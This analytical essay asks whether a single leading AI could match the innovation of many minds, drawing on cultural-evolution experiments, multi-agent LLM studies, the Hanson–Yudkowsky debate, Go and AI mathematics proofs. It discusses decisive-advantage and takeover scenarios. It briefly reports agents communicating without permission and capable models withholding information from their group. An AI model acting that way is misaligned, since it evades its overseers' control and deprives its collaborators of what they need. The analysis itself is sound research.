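Experimental results are mixed too. In *Human Cumulative Culture in the Laboratory* (Caldwell and Millen, 2010), people built paper aeroplanes after seeing earlier participants' designs, and larger groups did no better. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (Fay, De Kleine and colleagues, 2019) repeated the task with 543 students over eight generations. When each student saw one earlier plane, flights became 1.21 metres longer by the last generation. When they saw two or four, flights did not reliably improve, although the larger groups had better planes to copy at the start. Fay and colleagues suspect that the extra designs overloaded people's memory. Larger groups did have an advantage in some other experiments, where people could see the scores and study only the best example.

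*Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) reviews research on music and language, where larger populations do not clearly produce faster change. Beheim also studied more than 118,000 professional games of Go played since 1600 and found that opening moves were most varied when the number of players was intermediate.

A larger population probably helps in some conditions, especially when people can tell which example is best and copy it. But the evidence is too weak to support a general law that small groups stagnate, so Tasmania is not a good reason to expect a lone AI to stagnate.

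### Why software is different

An AI with no peers could preserve its abilities with one backup of its weights as well as with a million, because a computer can copy a file without any loss. In Henrich's formula, the logarithm is zero when N is 1, so skill declines unless the typical loss in copying is less than 0.577 times the spread. But Henrich notes that perfect copying would make both the loss and the spread zero, and average skill would then stay the same whatever the size of the population.

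Perfect copying also produces no lucky mistakes, so improvement has to come from another source, such as variations that a developer creates on purpose. The developer can test them and keep the original if none is better, which removes most of the risk of decline but keeps the advantage of making many attempts. Vaesen and colleagues consider it unrealistic for foragers to copy the best performer, but an AI company does something close to this when it compares many versions of a model and releases the one with the best results.

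An AI could still lose some knowledge and skills. An instance that learns something during a long project may pass it on through written notes, which can leave out details that later matter. A newly trained model may be worse than its predecessor at some tasks. Some of the skills a leading AI needs may belong to people, such as the technicians who keep a chip factory running. An AI that relied on a few hundred specialists for such work could face something like Henrich's problem, at least until it learned to do the work itself.

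Accurate copying also has a drawback. Schimmelpfennig, Razek and colleagues (2022) argue in *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* that combining different existing ideas has far more potential for innovation than small improvements or luck, and that very accurate transmission can reduce the variety available to combine. A company that replaces every older model with its best one loses whatever the older ones did differently. It could keep them running, but that would take computing power away from its best model.

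### How much research can run at once

If a developer can add researchers by copying files, the pace of discovery may be limited by how many of them can find useful work. Trammell compares research with ordinary production, where twice as many workers, machines and buildings can make at least twice as many goods by doing the same thing twice. But two teams that make the same discovery have made only one discovery between them. More researchers help only if they can divide the work into different tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results.

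The research equation allows for some waste, through a λ below 1, but it sets no maximum speed. With a λ of 0.75, for example, 10,000 times as many researchers always make progress 1,000 times faster. Trammell finds this implausible. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity within ten minutes. They would have to find, make and test possible improvements, probably several times over, and each round depends on the one before.

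Trammell therefore adds a second factor, parallelization technology, meaning whatever lets people or AIs divide, coordinate and recombine their work. An accurate simulator of the factory would count, because engineers could test many changes at once, and so would the software Anthropic has developed for coordinating teams of AI agents. Useful research effort then depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the means of using them in parallel. If current methods can make use of only 50,000 researchers in some field, expanding from 10,000 to 20 million would increase useful effort fivefold instead of 2,000-fold.

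AI research has at least two bottlenecks. Training runs and experiments include computations that must wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments but do not make each one finish sooner. Researchers also have to avoid repeating one another's work, learn from one another's results and divide promising directions among themselves. No company could get around these bottlenecks by trying every possible model at once. Even if each parameter were a single bit, a model with 10 trillion parameters would have 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible versions, which is too many even to store.

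AIs should be easier to coordinate than people, since they can start with the same knowledge and share code and experimental records directly. Trammell expects the switch from human to AI researchers to produce a large jump in how many can work together. But it would happen only once, and after that, further increases would depend on new methods, which are themselves the product of research. What follows depends on how quickly those methods improve:

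- If they improve at least as fast as useful research effort would otherwise grow, the limit makes no difference, and the standard models are right about whether an explosion happens.
- If they improve more slowly than that but faster than the technology being researched, an explosion still happens, but it takes longer.
- If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate, but progress does not keep accelerating.

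Nobody knows which case applies to AI. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit. If so, historical data would reveal little about the other limit. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how far they get in a fixed time. This could also help separate λ from β, which the history of computer chips cannot do.

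Such a limit would make it harder to win through numbers alone. If current methods could use only a million AI researchers, a leader with 20 million would make discoveries no faster than a rival with two million equally good ones. The leader would need better ways to coordinate its researchers or better judgement about which experiments to run. Trammell expects AI systems to improve their research judgement much faster than people can. He also mentions that AI researchers will presumably not be tempted to leave and start a competing company, an advantage that doesn't depend on parallel work.

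## How ideas pass between minds, and what sharing adds

Two populations of the same size can differ greatly in how many of their members learn from one another. A thousand people in one town and a thousand people spread over fifty valleys have the same number of potential inventors, but a good idea may reach the whole town in days and take years to cross the valleys. The research equation includes the number of researchers but not who talks to whom. This matters for an AI with few peers because its developer cannot create rivals to learn from but can decide which instances see one another's work.

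When people share what they know, nobody has to know everything the group knows. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* describes a study in which the BaYaka, hunter-gatherers in central Africa, used 32 medicinal plants, though no one person knew them all. But people tend to copy whoever is doing best, so if everyone can see everyone else, they may all work on improving the same idea while nobody looks at the alternatives. In the simulations in *Cultural selection shapes network structure*, more connected groups became more proficient but had fewer different skills.

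Researchers often picture a problem as a landscape in which better solutions are higher up. If there is only one peak, following the highest climber gets everyone to the top sooner. If there are several, following the highest climber may leave everyone on top of a lower peak, where every small step leads down. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues add that the best amount of connection depends on the size of the group. In a city, most people never meet, so more connections usually help, but a small team can easily have too many.

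### The potion experiment

Derex and Boyd (2016) ran the best-known test of this trade-off, reported in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*. They asked students to find a remedy for an imaginary virus. The test involved 144 students in groups of six, according to Pacific Standard's *Is There a Downside to Human Connection?*. Each student started with six ingredients, combined them three at a time and received a score for each remedy. The starting ingredients allowed 56 combinations, and each student had 72 attempts.

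Two of the 56 combinations also produced a new ingredient, either A1 or B1. The right remedy containing A1 produced A2, the right one containing A2 produced A3, and scores rose at each step. The B path worked the same way. To make a fourth-level ingredient, a student needed both A3 and B3.

In half of the groups, students saw the remedies of all five other members after every attempt. Each of the other groups was split into three pairs, and students at first saw only their partner's remedies. From the 36th attempt, individuals occasionally visited another pair.

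| Share of groups that found | Fully connected | Partly connected |
|---|---|---|
| A3 | 50% | 92% |
| B3 | 33% | 67% |
| Both | 0% | 58% |

All seven groups that found both ingredients combined them. If the arrangement made no difference, a split as lopsided as seven of 12 groups against none of 12 would happen by chance about once in 200 experiments.

The fully connected groups were ahead at first. In almost 70 percent of cases, students adopted a useful new ingredient within two attempts of its discovery, so the whole group quickly followed whichever path someone found first. Starting the other path then meant going back to basic ingredients and accepting lower scores. On average, these groups found their best remedy after only 35 of their 72 attempts.

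Five of the partly connected groups never reached the final combination. In three, all the pairs happened to take the same path, so separation did not produce variety. In the other two, the pairs started on different paths, but after meeting they all switched to the one that was doing better.

Derex and Boyd designed the potion game so that the best remedies required both paths. It shows what can happen when a breakthrough depends on combining separate lines of work, but not how often real breakthroughs depend on this. They also discuss an earlier experiment by Winter Mason and Duncan Watts, in which better-connected groups did better even though the map they searched had several peaks. Players in that experiment could jump to any point on the map, so one lucky guess could move a group off a lower peak. In the potion game, as in much technology, players could not reach the later steps without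 the earlier ones.

### What a group adds to a person

An earlier experiment in *The foundations of the human cultural niche* (Derex and Boyd, 2015) included people who worked alone. Students had 45 minutes to turn basic resources into tools, use the tools to cut logs, and build a totem pole from the logs. They needed at least eight discoveries to get a log. Each player received a separate score.

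| Arrangement | Players who built a totem | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 18% | 181 |
| Groups of three | 70% | 774 |
| Groups of six, fully connected | 87% | 1,461 |
| Groups of six, in three partly connected pairs | 100% | 1,275 |
| Groups of six who saw others' inventions but not how to make them | 65% | 654 |

Working in a fully connected group of six raised the average score eightfold over working alone. Seventy percent of the members of these groups scored at least 1,250, the best score among the 60 people who worked alone. Fully and partially connected groups had similar average scores, with no statistically significant difference, so the large effect in the potion game does not appear in every task that involves combining things.

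The groups also put in more work. Six people playing for 45 minutes put in four and a half hours between them, and nobody played alone for that long. Comparing a group with one person who played for the same total time would be especially useful for AI, because a developer can often choose between running one instance for longer and running several at once.

Derex and Boyd also tested simple computer programs that combined items at random. These scored 51 alone and 99 in groups of six, so sharing roughly doubled their scores, while it multiplied people's by eight. Reasoning made other players' discoveries more useful, perhaps because people could work out from them what to try next. This suggests that a clever AI might gain more from other minds than a simple one, even if it could also do more alone.

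### How much separation is best

In simulations, researchers can vary a population's size and its connections separately, though the results depend on the rules they choose. In *Divide and conquer*, Derex, Perreault and Boyd (2018) simulated 600 people who invented improvements, copied one another with occasional mistakes and sometimes visited other groups. They varied how many different items a person had to know before making the next improvement.

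When an invention required knowing only the earlier steps on a single path, one group of 600 produced the most complex technology. When improving on a technology of complexity five required about eight different items, five groups of 120 did best, and when it required about 13, ten groups of 60 did best. Sixty groups of ten never did best, because such small groups kept losing their more complex inventions. Frequent visits between groups reduced the benefit of separation. With ten groups, raising the chance of a visit from 1 to 10 percent per step made the groups more alike and their technology less complex.

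The small groups lost inventions mainly because people made mistakes copying them. Software avoids most such mistakes, so a developer could probably divide its instances into more groups than would be wise for people. The main drawback would be that good ideas would take longer to spread.

In *Social network architecture and the tempo of cumulative cultural evolution*, Cantor, Chimento and colleagues (2021) simulated a version of the potion game with populations of 64, 144 and 324. They estimate that fully connected populations were 65 percent slower to combine the two paths than partly connected ones with random links. Networks with tight clusters and few links between them could make the combination easier to reach, but they also slowed its spread and made new products more likely to die out.

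No single structure was always best. Networks of groups nested inside larger groups, a pattern found among modern hunter-gatherers, were the slowest in seven of 11 combinations of population size and number of links. Runs with the same settings also varied so much that early luck seems to have mattered more than which partly connected structure was used.

In Moser and Smaldino (2023), *Innovation-facilitating networks create inequality*, simulated populations of every size needed about the same total number of attempts to reach the final combination. Ten times as many agents therefore took roughly a tenth as many rounds, which corresponds to a λ of about 1. Real research is unlikely to divide so neatly, because some attempts have to wait for slow experiments, and none did in the game. Populations with fewer links did better at every size. The most successful agents tended to be near the centre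 of the network, and they could look like geniuses even though all the agents followed the same rules.

### When scientists lose their peers

Games and simulations leave out most of what scientists do for one another, such as criticising drafts and suggesting problems. Economists have studied the effects of this help by looking at events that suddenly took colleagues away.

In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang followed the co-authors of 112 eminent life scientists who died prematurely and unexpectedly. The co-authors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8 percent and stayed lower. The loss depended more on how close their research topics were to the dead scientist's than on whether the two had worked in the same place. This suggests that the co-authors had lost a source of ideas and not just help from someone nearby.

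In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died prematurely. After the deaths, former collaborators published less in those fields, but outsiders published about 8 percent more. The outsiders drew on different earlier research, and a disproportionate number of their papers became highly cited. A leading scientist can apparently help close colleagues while discouraging people with other approaches.

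Waldinger (2012), in *Peer Effects in Science*, used a much larger shock. In 1933, the Nazi government began to dismiss Jewish and politically unwelcome scholars from German universities. Some departments lost several of their best scientists and others lost nobody. Waldinger compared the physicists, chemists and mathematicians who remained, using records from 1925 to 1938, and found no evidence that losing local colleagues reduced their productivity, even when those colleagues were outstanding. But an earlier version of the paper estimated that losing a co-author of average quality reduced output by about 12.5 percent in physics and 16.5 percent in chemistry.

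The First World War cut off access to ideas as well as people. Contact between scientists on the two sides collapsed after 1914, and a boycott of scientists from the defeated countries prolonged the break after the war. In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) compared scientists who had relied on the best recent research from abroad with those who had relied on research from home. The first group later published fewer papers in leading journals and produced less work that earned a Nobel nomination. The decline was twice as large for those who had relied on the top 1 percent of research as for those who had relied on the top 3 percent.

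These results suggest that access to the best ideas and to close collaborators matters more than having good scientists in the same building. A leading AI that could still read everyone's papers would keep much of what the wartime scientists lost. But all of these scientists still had many peers. The 5 to 8 percent decline is the effect of losing one very good colleague, and losing every colleague could be much worse.

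### Teams of AI agents

Developers can test sharing among AI agents much more directly, by giving the same task to one agent and to a team. But a team of six may beat one agent only because it used six times as much computing. To test teamwork fairly, developers need to give the single agent as much computing as the whole team.

In an early experiment similar to the potion game, Nisioti, Risi and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Innovation in Groups of Large Language Models*, had six copies of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 play a game in which players combine items, such as fire and water to make steam, and can discover hundreds of others. In some groups, every agent saw what all the others had tried, while in others the agents worked in three pairs and sometimes visited another pair. The paired groups discovered more, but only when the researchers automatically gave each agent its neighbours' discoveries.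 When agents had to copy discoveries themselves, they did so slowly and the grouping made no difference.

Both arrangements had six agents with 200 steps each, but the fully connected agents processed longer instructions, so total computing was only roughly equal. The groups also beat single agents when copying was automatic, but in that comparison no single agent had as many steps as the whole group combined. The model was weak by current standards and, when working alone, did no better than random combination.

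A much larger comparison, by Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, did hold total computing equal. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of task. Each model worked either as one agent or in one of four kinds of team. In the simplest kind, agents worked separately and a program joined their answers together. Other teams had a coordinator, debated among themselves, or did both. These are the average success rates:

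| Task | One agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Web research | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 66% | 56% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 35% | 17% |

Financial analysis was easy to divide, since one agent could read company filings while another read the news. But Minecraft tasks required steps in a fixed order. To build one wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and made the wall. A team had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, although neither job needed a separate agent. The team used much of its budget on messages.

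Averaged across all tasks and team types, teams performed 0.3 percent worse than a single agent. Kim, Gu and colleagues found that teams rarely helped once a single agent succeeded more than about 45 percent of the time. The office tasks were a small exception, where one kind of team improved on a single agent's 63 percent success rate. The journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), describes the threshold as a practical rule for choosing a system, not a universal principle.

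The teams also duplicated a lot of work. Duplication measured 0.41 for teams with a coordinator and 0.50 for teams that debated. Kim, Gu and colleagues describe this measure as the fraction of subtasks that more than one agent did, but elsewhere they define it as the similarity of the agents' outputs, so these figures can only roughly be read as 41 and 50 percent of subtasks. Some duplication was useful because agents could catch one another's mistakes. Communication also added many turns. One agent took about seven turns to complete a task, while teams of about three with a coordinator took about 28.

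The budget averaged only 4,800 tokens per attempt, about 1 percent of the 500,000 that Chan and colleagues count as a researcher's working day. A team of four agents would have had about 1,200 tokens each, including their messages. A company with plenty of computing power could give every agent enough tokens to do its own work properly. The results are therefore good evidence that teams can waste a tight budget, but weaker evidence about what a very large team could achieve on a research problem that takes weeks.

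Newer experiments have used stronger models and longer tasks. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *AREAL-RSI*, asked teams of four agents to speed up kernels, the small programs that do calculations on AI chips. The agents worked independently, shared their findings, or shared findings while taking different research roles. In every arrangement, all four agents worked on the whole problem. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and the weaker GPT-5.6 Luna, each tried four kernels. One of the eight model-kernel pairs failed under all three arrangements.

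Sharing alone produced a faster kernel than independent work in five of the seven remaining cases. In the other two, both with the weaker model, its kernels were 13 and 31 percent slower. Sharing combined with different roles produced the fastest kernel in all seven. These kernels took 1.9 to 27.5 percent less time to run than those from independent work, and 1.3 to 33.9 percent less than those from sharing alone.

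The system also limited what agents shared. A leading agent could pass a well-supported finding to any agent that might need it, but it could recruit only one extra agent to help with an unsolved problem. Zhou and colleagues worried that announcing every failure would draw the whole team into the same doubtful diagnosis. The limit is a deliberate version of the partial connection in the potion game. They did not test it separately from the roles, though, so either could explain the improvement.

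These teams all had four agents, but Zhou and colleagues did not measure whether the teams used the same total amount of computing. They also ran each comparison only once, so some of the smaller differences could be luck. In another test, their full system beat a single agent on kernel speed, but each member of the team had as much time as the single agent. That result shows the benefit of using more computing in an organised way, not of teamwork alone.

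Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, varied the size of a team from one agent to 32 on eight web programming tasks. The title refers to a classic book on why adding programmers can slow a project down. Tokens per agent fell until the team reached around eight agents, then rose. Total tokens kept rising as the team grew, so larger teams used more computing overall.

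Eight agents is therefore not necessarily the best team size. Tokens per agent can fall simply because each agent does less, and Wu and colleagues did not report whether the larger teams built better software. In a separate comparison that used nearly equal numbers of tokens, their structured team completed 86 percent of the required functions, against 82 percent for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but took about a third longer. The comparison covered only five tasks, so it shows no clear winner.

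Agents may also cooperate badly for reasons unrelated to the resources that messages use. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two coding models working together did worse than one alone. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested eight models instructed to maximise their group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 achieved only 17 percent of the best possible group result, while the weaker o3-mini achieved 50 percent. Several capable models withheld information even though they gained nothing by it. Small rewards for sharing helped those models, and clearer communication rules helped the models that were willing to cooperate but bad at it. Developers should be able to train models to be both willing and competent, so this weakness is probably temporary.

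### One project whose instances share everything

A single project could connect its instances more completely than any human group. It could give them all the same research records and regularly train a new model on everything they had learned. That would be a great advantage on problems where progress means refining one approach, since an improvement found by one instance would soon be available to millions. On problems like the potion game, it could lead millions of instances to pursue the same approach and miss better ones.

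Even such a project would have to limit direct communication. A million instances form about 500 billion pairs, so they cannot all discuss their work with one another. They would need summaries, shared databases or coordinators, and whoever designs these decides which ideas get attention. Summaries that rank approaches by their latest results will tend to hide the ones that start slowly.

The project could avoid much of this problem without rivals by keeping some teams apart for a while. It would be harder to make the teams explore different things, because copies of one model tend to make the same choices. If three pairs in the potion game each choose a path by tossing a coin, all three choose the same path a quarter of the time. This happens to match the game's results, in which all three pairs chose the same path in three of 12 groups. If each pair instead had a 90 percent chance of choosing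 path A, all three would choose the same path 73 percent of the time.

A manager could assign some teams to path B if it knows that path B exists and is willing to support work that looks worse for months. The manager would also have to keep the teams separate, which may be difficult if agents find ways to communicate without permission, as OpenAI's 1,200 agents did.

Rivals may explore different paths without anyone planning it. Derex and colleagues mention Jared Diamond's argument that Europe benefited from having many competing states, because if one didn't pursue an innovation, another did. They add that many other factors probably contributed to Europe's technological rise. Still, a project with no peers would have to fund its own dissenters, and it could cancel their work whenever it wanted the computing power for something else. A rival that believed in a different path would keep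 working on it whatever the leader thought.

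## Whether one better mind can stand in for many

The first premise of the argument for a lone winner is that one system can do the innovative work of many minds. A leader whose AI could find all the good ideas itself would have less need of rivals and dissenters. To see how far intelligence alone would get, we can imagine an AI as capable as a very good human professional that cannot be copied and thinks no faster than a person.

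### A mind that nobody can copy

If this AI were alone on an island with a robot body as able as a human one and a library of 100,000 books, it would need about 60 years to read them all at a normal human pace without stopping. Its memory is a computer file, so it would not lose skills the way Henrich thinks small populations can. But it would have to do everything with one pair of hands. A book might explain how to make a computer chip, but the AI would first have to dig up ore, build furnaces and make thousands of tools that other people normally make. After decades, it would probably have a comfortable workshop and pose no threat to anyone who visited.

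In a world of eight billion people, the same AI could buy tools and read new discoveries, so it would achieve far more than on the island. It would never sleep, so it could work as many hours as four or five full-time employees. It might make a great discovery or start a large company, as some people do, but the world already has about nine million researchers. A few people with ordinary human minds have gained enormous power as dictators by getting millions of others to cooperate, but none of them came to rule the world.

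In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) attributes a similar view to Hanson but notes that Hanson had not confirmed it. On this view, a single human-level AI matters little in an economy of more than seven billion people, and the rest of the world contributes far more to AI progress than the AI's work on itself.

Copying would change this most directly. Chan and colleagues estimate 20 million AI researchers, more than twice the number of human ones, so the copies could do more than all human scientists on work that can be split up. Speed would help with long chains of reasoning. At 10,000 times human speed, the AI on the island could read the library in just over two days, though it could not dig ore any faster.

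Higher quality is harder to assess because nobody can say how many ordinary minds it would take to match a much better one. If no number could match it, the first premise holds even without copies.

### Chimpanzees and humans

Yudkowsky's main evidence for the power of a better mind is human evolution. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's but has the same main parts, and the two lineages separated only six or seven million years ago. Yet people have built cities and spacecraft, while the few hundred thousand surviving chimpanzees live in forests that people could cut down. If evolution got so much power from such modest changes without planning, AI developers might also find modest changes with enormous effects.

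Yudkowsky also points out in the 2013 paper that evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus*, an earlier and smaller-brained ancestor, to *Homo erectus*. Each step took about two million years, by rough fossil dates. If each improvement in thinking required exponentially more effort than the last, the second step should have taken much longer. Yudkowsky calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified", and time is a poor measure of effort because natural selection may have favoured intelligence more strongly in one period than in the other.

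Hanson replies that humans did better than other primates mainly because they shared culture. In a passage quoted in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016), he argues that the difference in brains was modest and at first only let humans innovate faster, without directly improving their performance. He adds that sharing culture plausibly has a threshold, so a small difference in brains could have had a huge effect.

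If everyone who knows a skill teaches it to 0.9 other people on average, only 12 percent as many people know it after 20 generations, and it soon disappears. If they teach it to 1.1 people, almost seven times as many know it after 20 generations. Being only about a fifth better at teaching can therefore determine whether a group accumulates knowledge or loses it.

A species crosses such a threshold only once. An AI that has learned from most of humanity's writing already has the benefits of culture, so on Hanson's account we should not expect a slightly better AI to make another leap of the same size. The timing of human progress partly supports this. People with brains much like ours have existed for about 300,000 years, but farming, cities and industry all came in the last 12,000 or so, without any comparable change in the brain.

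The passage lists 15 arguments, including that most research progress does not come from a few geniuses and that intelligence is not vastly more useful in research than in other work. Hanson gives little support for them. When a reader complained that the works he cites make a much weaker case, Muehlhauser agreed.

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* answers the argument from culture. Yudkowsky observes that people could not use any of the gains from farming, science or computers to build better brains. An AI could use its gains to improve itself, so it could grow much faster than we did, even if culture does explain human history. This is a reasonable answer, but it makes the case for a decisive advantage depend much less on the first premise and more on the second. The AI would win because each improvement helps it make further ones, even if it started out only slightly better than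 its rivals.

The paper also describes an "intelligence fizzle", a scenario in which this fails because results grow only with the logarithm of effort. Millions of minds as good as the mathematician John von Neumann would then achieve little more than one such mind would. A single mind could stand in for many, but only because the others would add so little, and it would not threaten anyone.

In 2007, a team led by Esther Herrmann gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees and 105 children aged two and a half. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on tasks about space, quantities and causes, but much better on social tasks such as copying a solution. This result favours Hanson, although some human advantages in reasoning may not appear until children are older.

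Researchers could vary an AI model's quality separately from its contact with other minds. They could give an old model and a much better one the same library and computing budget, and cut both off from anyone else's new work. If Hanson is right, even the better model should soon run short of ideas, and access to other minds should help it a lot. If Yudkowsky is right, the better model should keep making discoveries that no number of copies of the old one could match. Nobody has reported such a test on open-ended research, but board games and mathematics provide partial substitutes.

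### Chess and Go

In 1999, the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, played a single game over the internet against "the World", a team of more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries. Four young players advised the team, which discussed the game on a public forum and voted on each move. On its tenth move, the World played a new idea from one of the advisers, 15-year-old Irina Krush, which led to a complicated and unusual position. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves. He said he had never put so much effort into any other game.

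The World's numbers did not make up for Kasparov's greater skill, but discussion and good advice made the team far stronger than its average member. One game is weak evidence, and chess suits a lone expert better than research does. The World could play only one move at a time, so a brilliant suggestion had no effect unless it won the vote. In research, 50,000 people can try different ideas at once and keep whichever works. Kasparov also benefited from other people's thinking, since he had studied centuries of their games and could read the World's forum.

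Go is a better example of isolation. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned partly from human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules and played itself 4.9 million times in three days. It then won 100 games to none against the version that had beaten Lee. People had developed Go strategy for well over a thousand years, so one system had done the work of a great many minds without learning from any of them.

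AlphaGo Zero had two advantages that a researcher usually lacks. It always had an opponent at its own level because it played itself, and it knew for certain who had won as soon as each game ended. A biologist, by contrast, may wait months for a result and then not know what it means.

Beheim examined records of games between humans to see whether superhuman programs had made human opening strategy obsolete. He found only a modest, short-lived disruption in the distribution of opening moves, which suggests that human and AI play had converged. But his analysis concentrates on the first two moves, so it could miss larger changes later in the opening. He also cites work by Minkyu Shin and colleagues, who found that people became more skilful and tried more new moves once they could learn from the programs.

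Beheim describes one case in which a trusted human player had a sharper effect. In 1996, Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the century, criticised an increasingly popular reply to a particular opening. The reply had a respectable winning record, but it soon vanished from professional play. These cases are about influence, which depends on what other people choose to copy. They cannot show how much a superior mind could discover if it kept its ideas to itself, but they suggest that a leader that publishes its work may help its competitors improve.

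### The Unique Games proof

In October 2026, OpenAI published an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, one of the best-known problems in theoretical computer science. The conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, concerns puzzles with many constraints, such as rules about which colours neighbouring points may have. Roughly, it states that even a poor approximate solution can be extremely hard to find (Quanta Magazine, *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof, Researchers Raced to Beat*, 2026). For some puzzles, it would be possible to satisfy nearly all the constraints at once, but no efficient method could reliably satisfy even a small share of them.

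The proof seems to take a different approach from the one experts were already pursuing, rather than just getting there faster. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes the first reactions of his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. She wrote that the proof introduces a completely new code (here, a way of representing information with built-in redundancy) and builds it recursively. It uses neither the "long code" nor the "short code" familiar to specialists. She also found the paper so badly written that she needed AI to help her read it. The program Lean, which checks proofs step by step, had verified the proof before any human understood it.

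The Unique Games proof was one of 372 results that OpenAI released together. OpenAI attributed most of them to a single AI agent answering a single prompt (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*), so the Unique Games proof probably came from one agent, though it may be an exception. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives the average amount of computing as equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly converts this to between 1 million and 20 million tokens. By Chan and colleagues' measure of 500,000 tokens a day, that is 2 to 40 days of work by one researcher.

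OpenAI had used a very different method a month earlier. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents an AI proof that the standard equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time, which had been an open question for about 90 years. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports that 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours. If all of them ran the whole time, one agent would have needed about 100 years to match their hours. The computing power cost millions of dollars, according to a Scientific American report in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

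OpenAI has not reported how a single agent would have done on the fluid equations, or whether a smaller team would have been enough. We therefore can't conclude from this case that one mind is enough for some great problems while others need many.

The number of agents also mattered in the October release. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, which means the model got results on about 9 percent of them. If the failures took as long as the successes, one agent trying the problems in turn would have needed 12,000 hours, or 500 days. Running many agents at once let OpenAI find out much sooner which problems its model could solve.

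The agents' proofs also draw on earlier human research, and some draw on one another. Leech and colleagues note that one proof, about whether an algorithm can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions, depends on two other new results in the release. Outside checking mattered too, since within four days 14 proofs had needed repairs and OpenAI had withdrawn three others. This makes the agents much more like the AI with the library than like AlphaGo Zero. Even so, human specialists had the same library for 24 years and did not find the Unique Games proof, which is strong evidence that a better mind is valuable.

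### The Cohen-Lenstra proof

Google DeepMind announced a major result of its own in December 2026, and this one openly relied on a team. It concerns how numbers break down into factors. Ordinary whole numbers break down into primes in only one way, but this rule can fail in larger number systems called quadratic fields, and an object called the class group measures how badly it fails. In the 1980s, Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted several statistical patterns in class groups. Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) reports that DeepMind's AI proved one of these predictions. The theorem is that, across all imaginary quadratic fields, the class group has on average exactly 2 elements x for which 5x = 0, where 5x means five copies of x combined.

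Mathematicians had proved the version for 3 in 1971 but could not even show that the average for 5 stayed below some fixed limit. *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026), a Chinese news report by 新智元, describes how the AI system Cogentic solved the version for 5. A coordinator gives different lines of attack to several agents, which work on them in parallel. One group of reviewers criticises each draft separately, and another compares drafts from the same round to find shared blind spots. The reviewers treat every step as wrong until they see it proved. When a draft fails, the system saves its valid intermediate results in a shared ledger and records the dead ends.

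The designers also forbid the coordinator to hold mathematical opinions, so it cannot steer every agent towards the approach it favours. These rules address the tendency of copies to make the same mistakes and try the same approach.

The agents reached the answer in stages. They first showed that the average could grow only extremely slowly, then that it had a fixed limit, and finally that it was exactly 2. A change of viewpoint made the problem much easier. They paired each x with a second element y that satisfies two simpler conditions:

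y = 2x and 2y = −x

Substituting the first into the second gives 4x = −x, so 5x = 0. The two linked conditions brought the problem close to the case of 3, which mathematicians already understood, but counting the solutions still required methods from another field.

A single mind can have such an idea, but several agents on different paths are more likely to produce one. The reviewers and the ledger then make the team less likely to lose a good idea because the draft containing it is bad. DeepMind has not reported how a single agent would have done with the same total computing power, so the result is evidence that quality and numbers help in combination, but it doesn't show how much each contributed.

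The mathematician Carlo Pagano also contributed. He guided the system, according to Radar Digital, but 新智元 reports that he understood the central idea only after the agents had finished the proof. He then extended the method from 5 to every odd prime and gave it back to the agents, which used it to find a new proof of the 1971 theorem and to prove several new results. Pagano did not find the original proof but could still see how to make it more useful, so even a mind that is much better at proving theorems may gain from colleagues who are worse at it.

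### Work that takes time however clever the researcher

Mathematics needs thought and computing power, but no factories or patients. In most fields, part of the work takes just as long when the researcher thinks faster. If AI can do a share f of the work s times faster, and the rest takes as long as before, then the whole project speeds up by

speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If an AI can speed up only nine-tenths of the work on a project, even an infinitely fast AI can make the project only ten times faster, because the remaining tenth still takes as long as it did. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

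| Share of work that AI speeds up | AI 10 times faster | AI 100 times faster | AI 1,000 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
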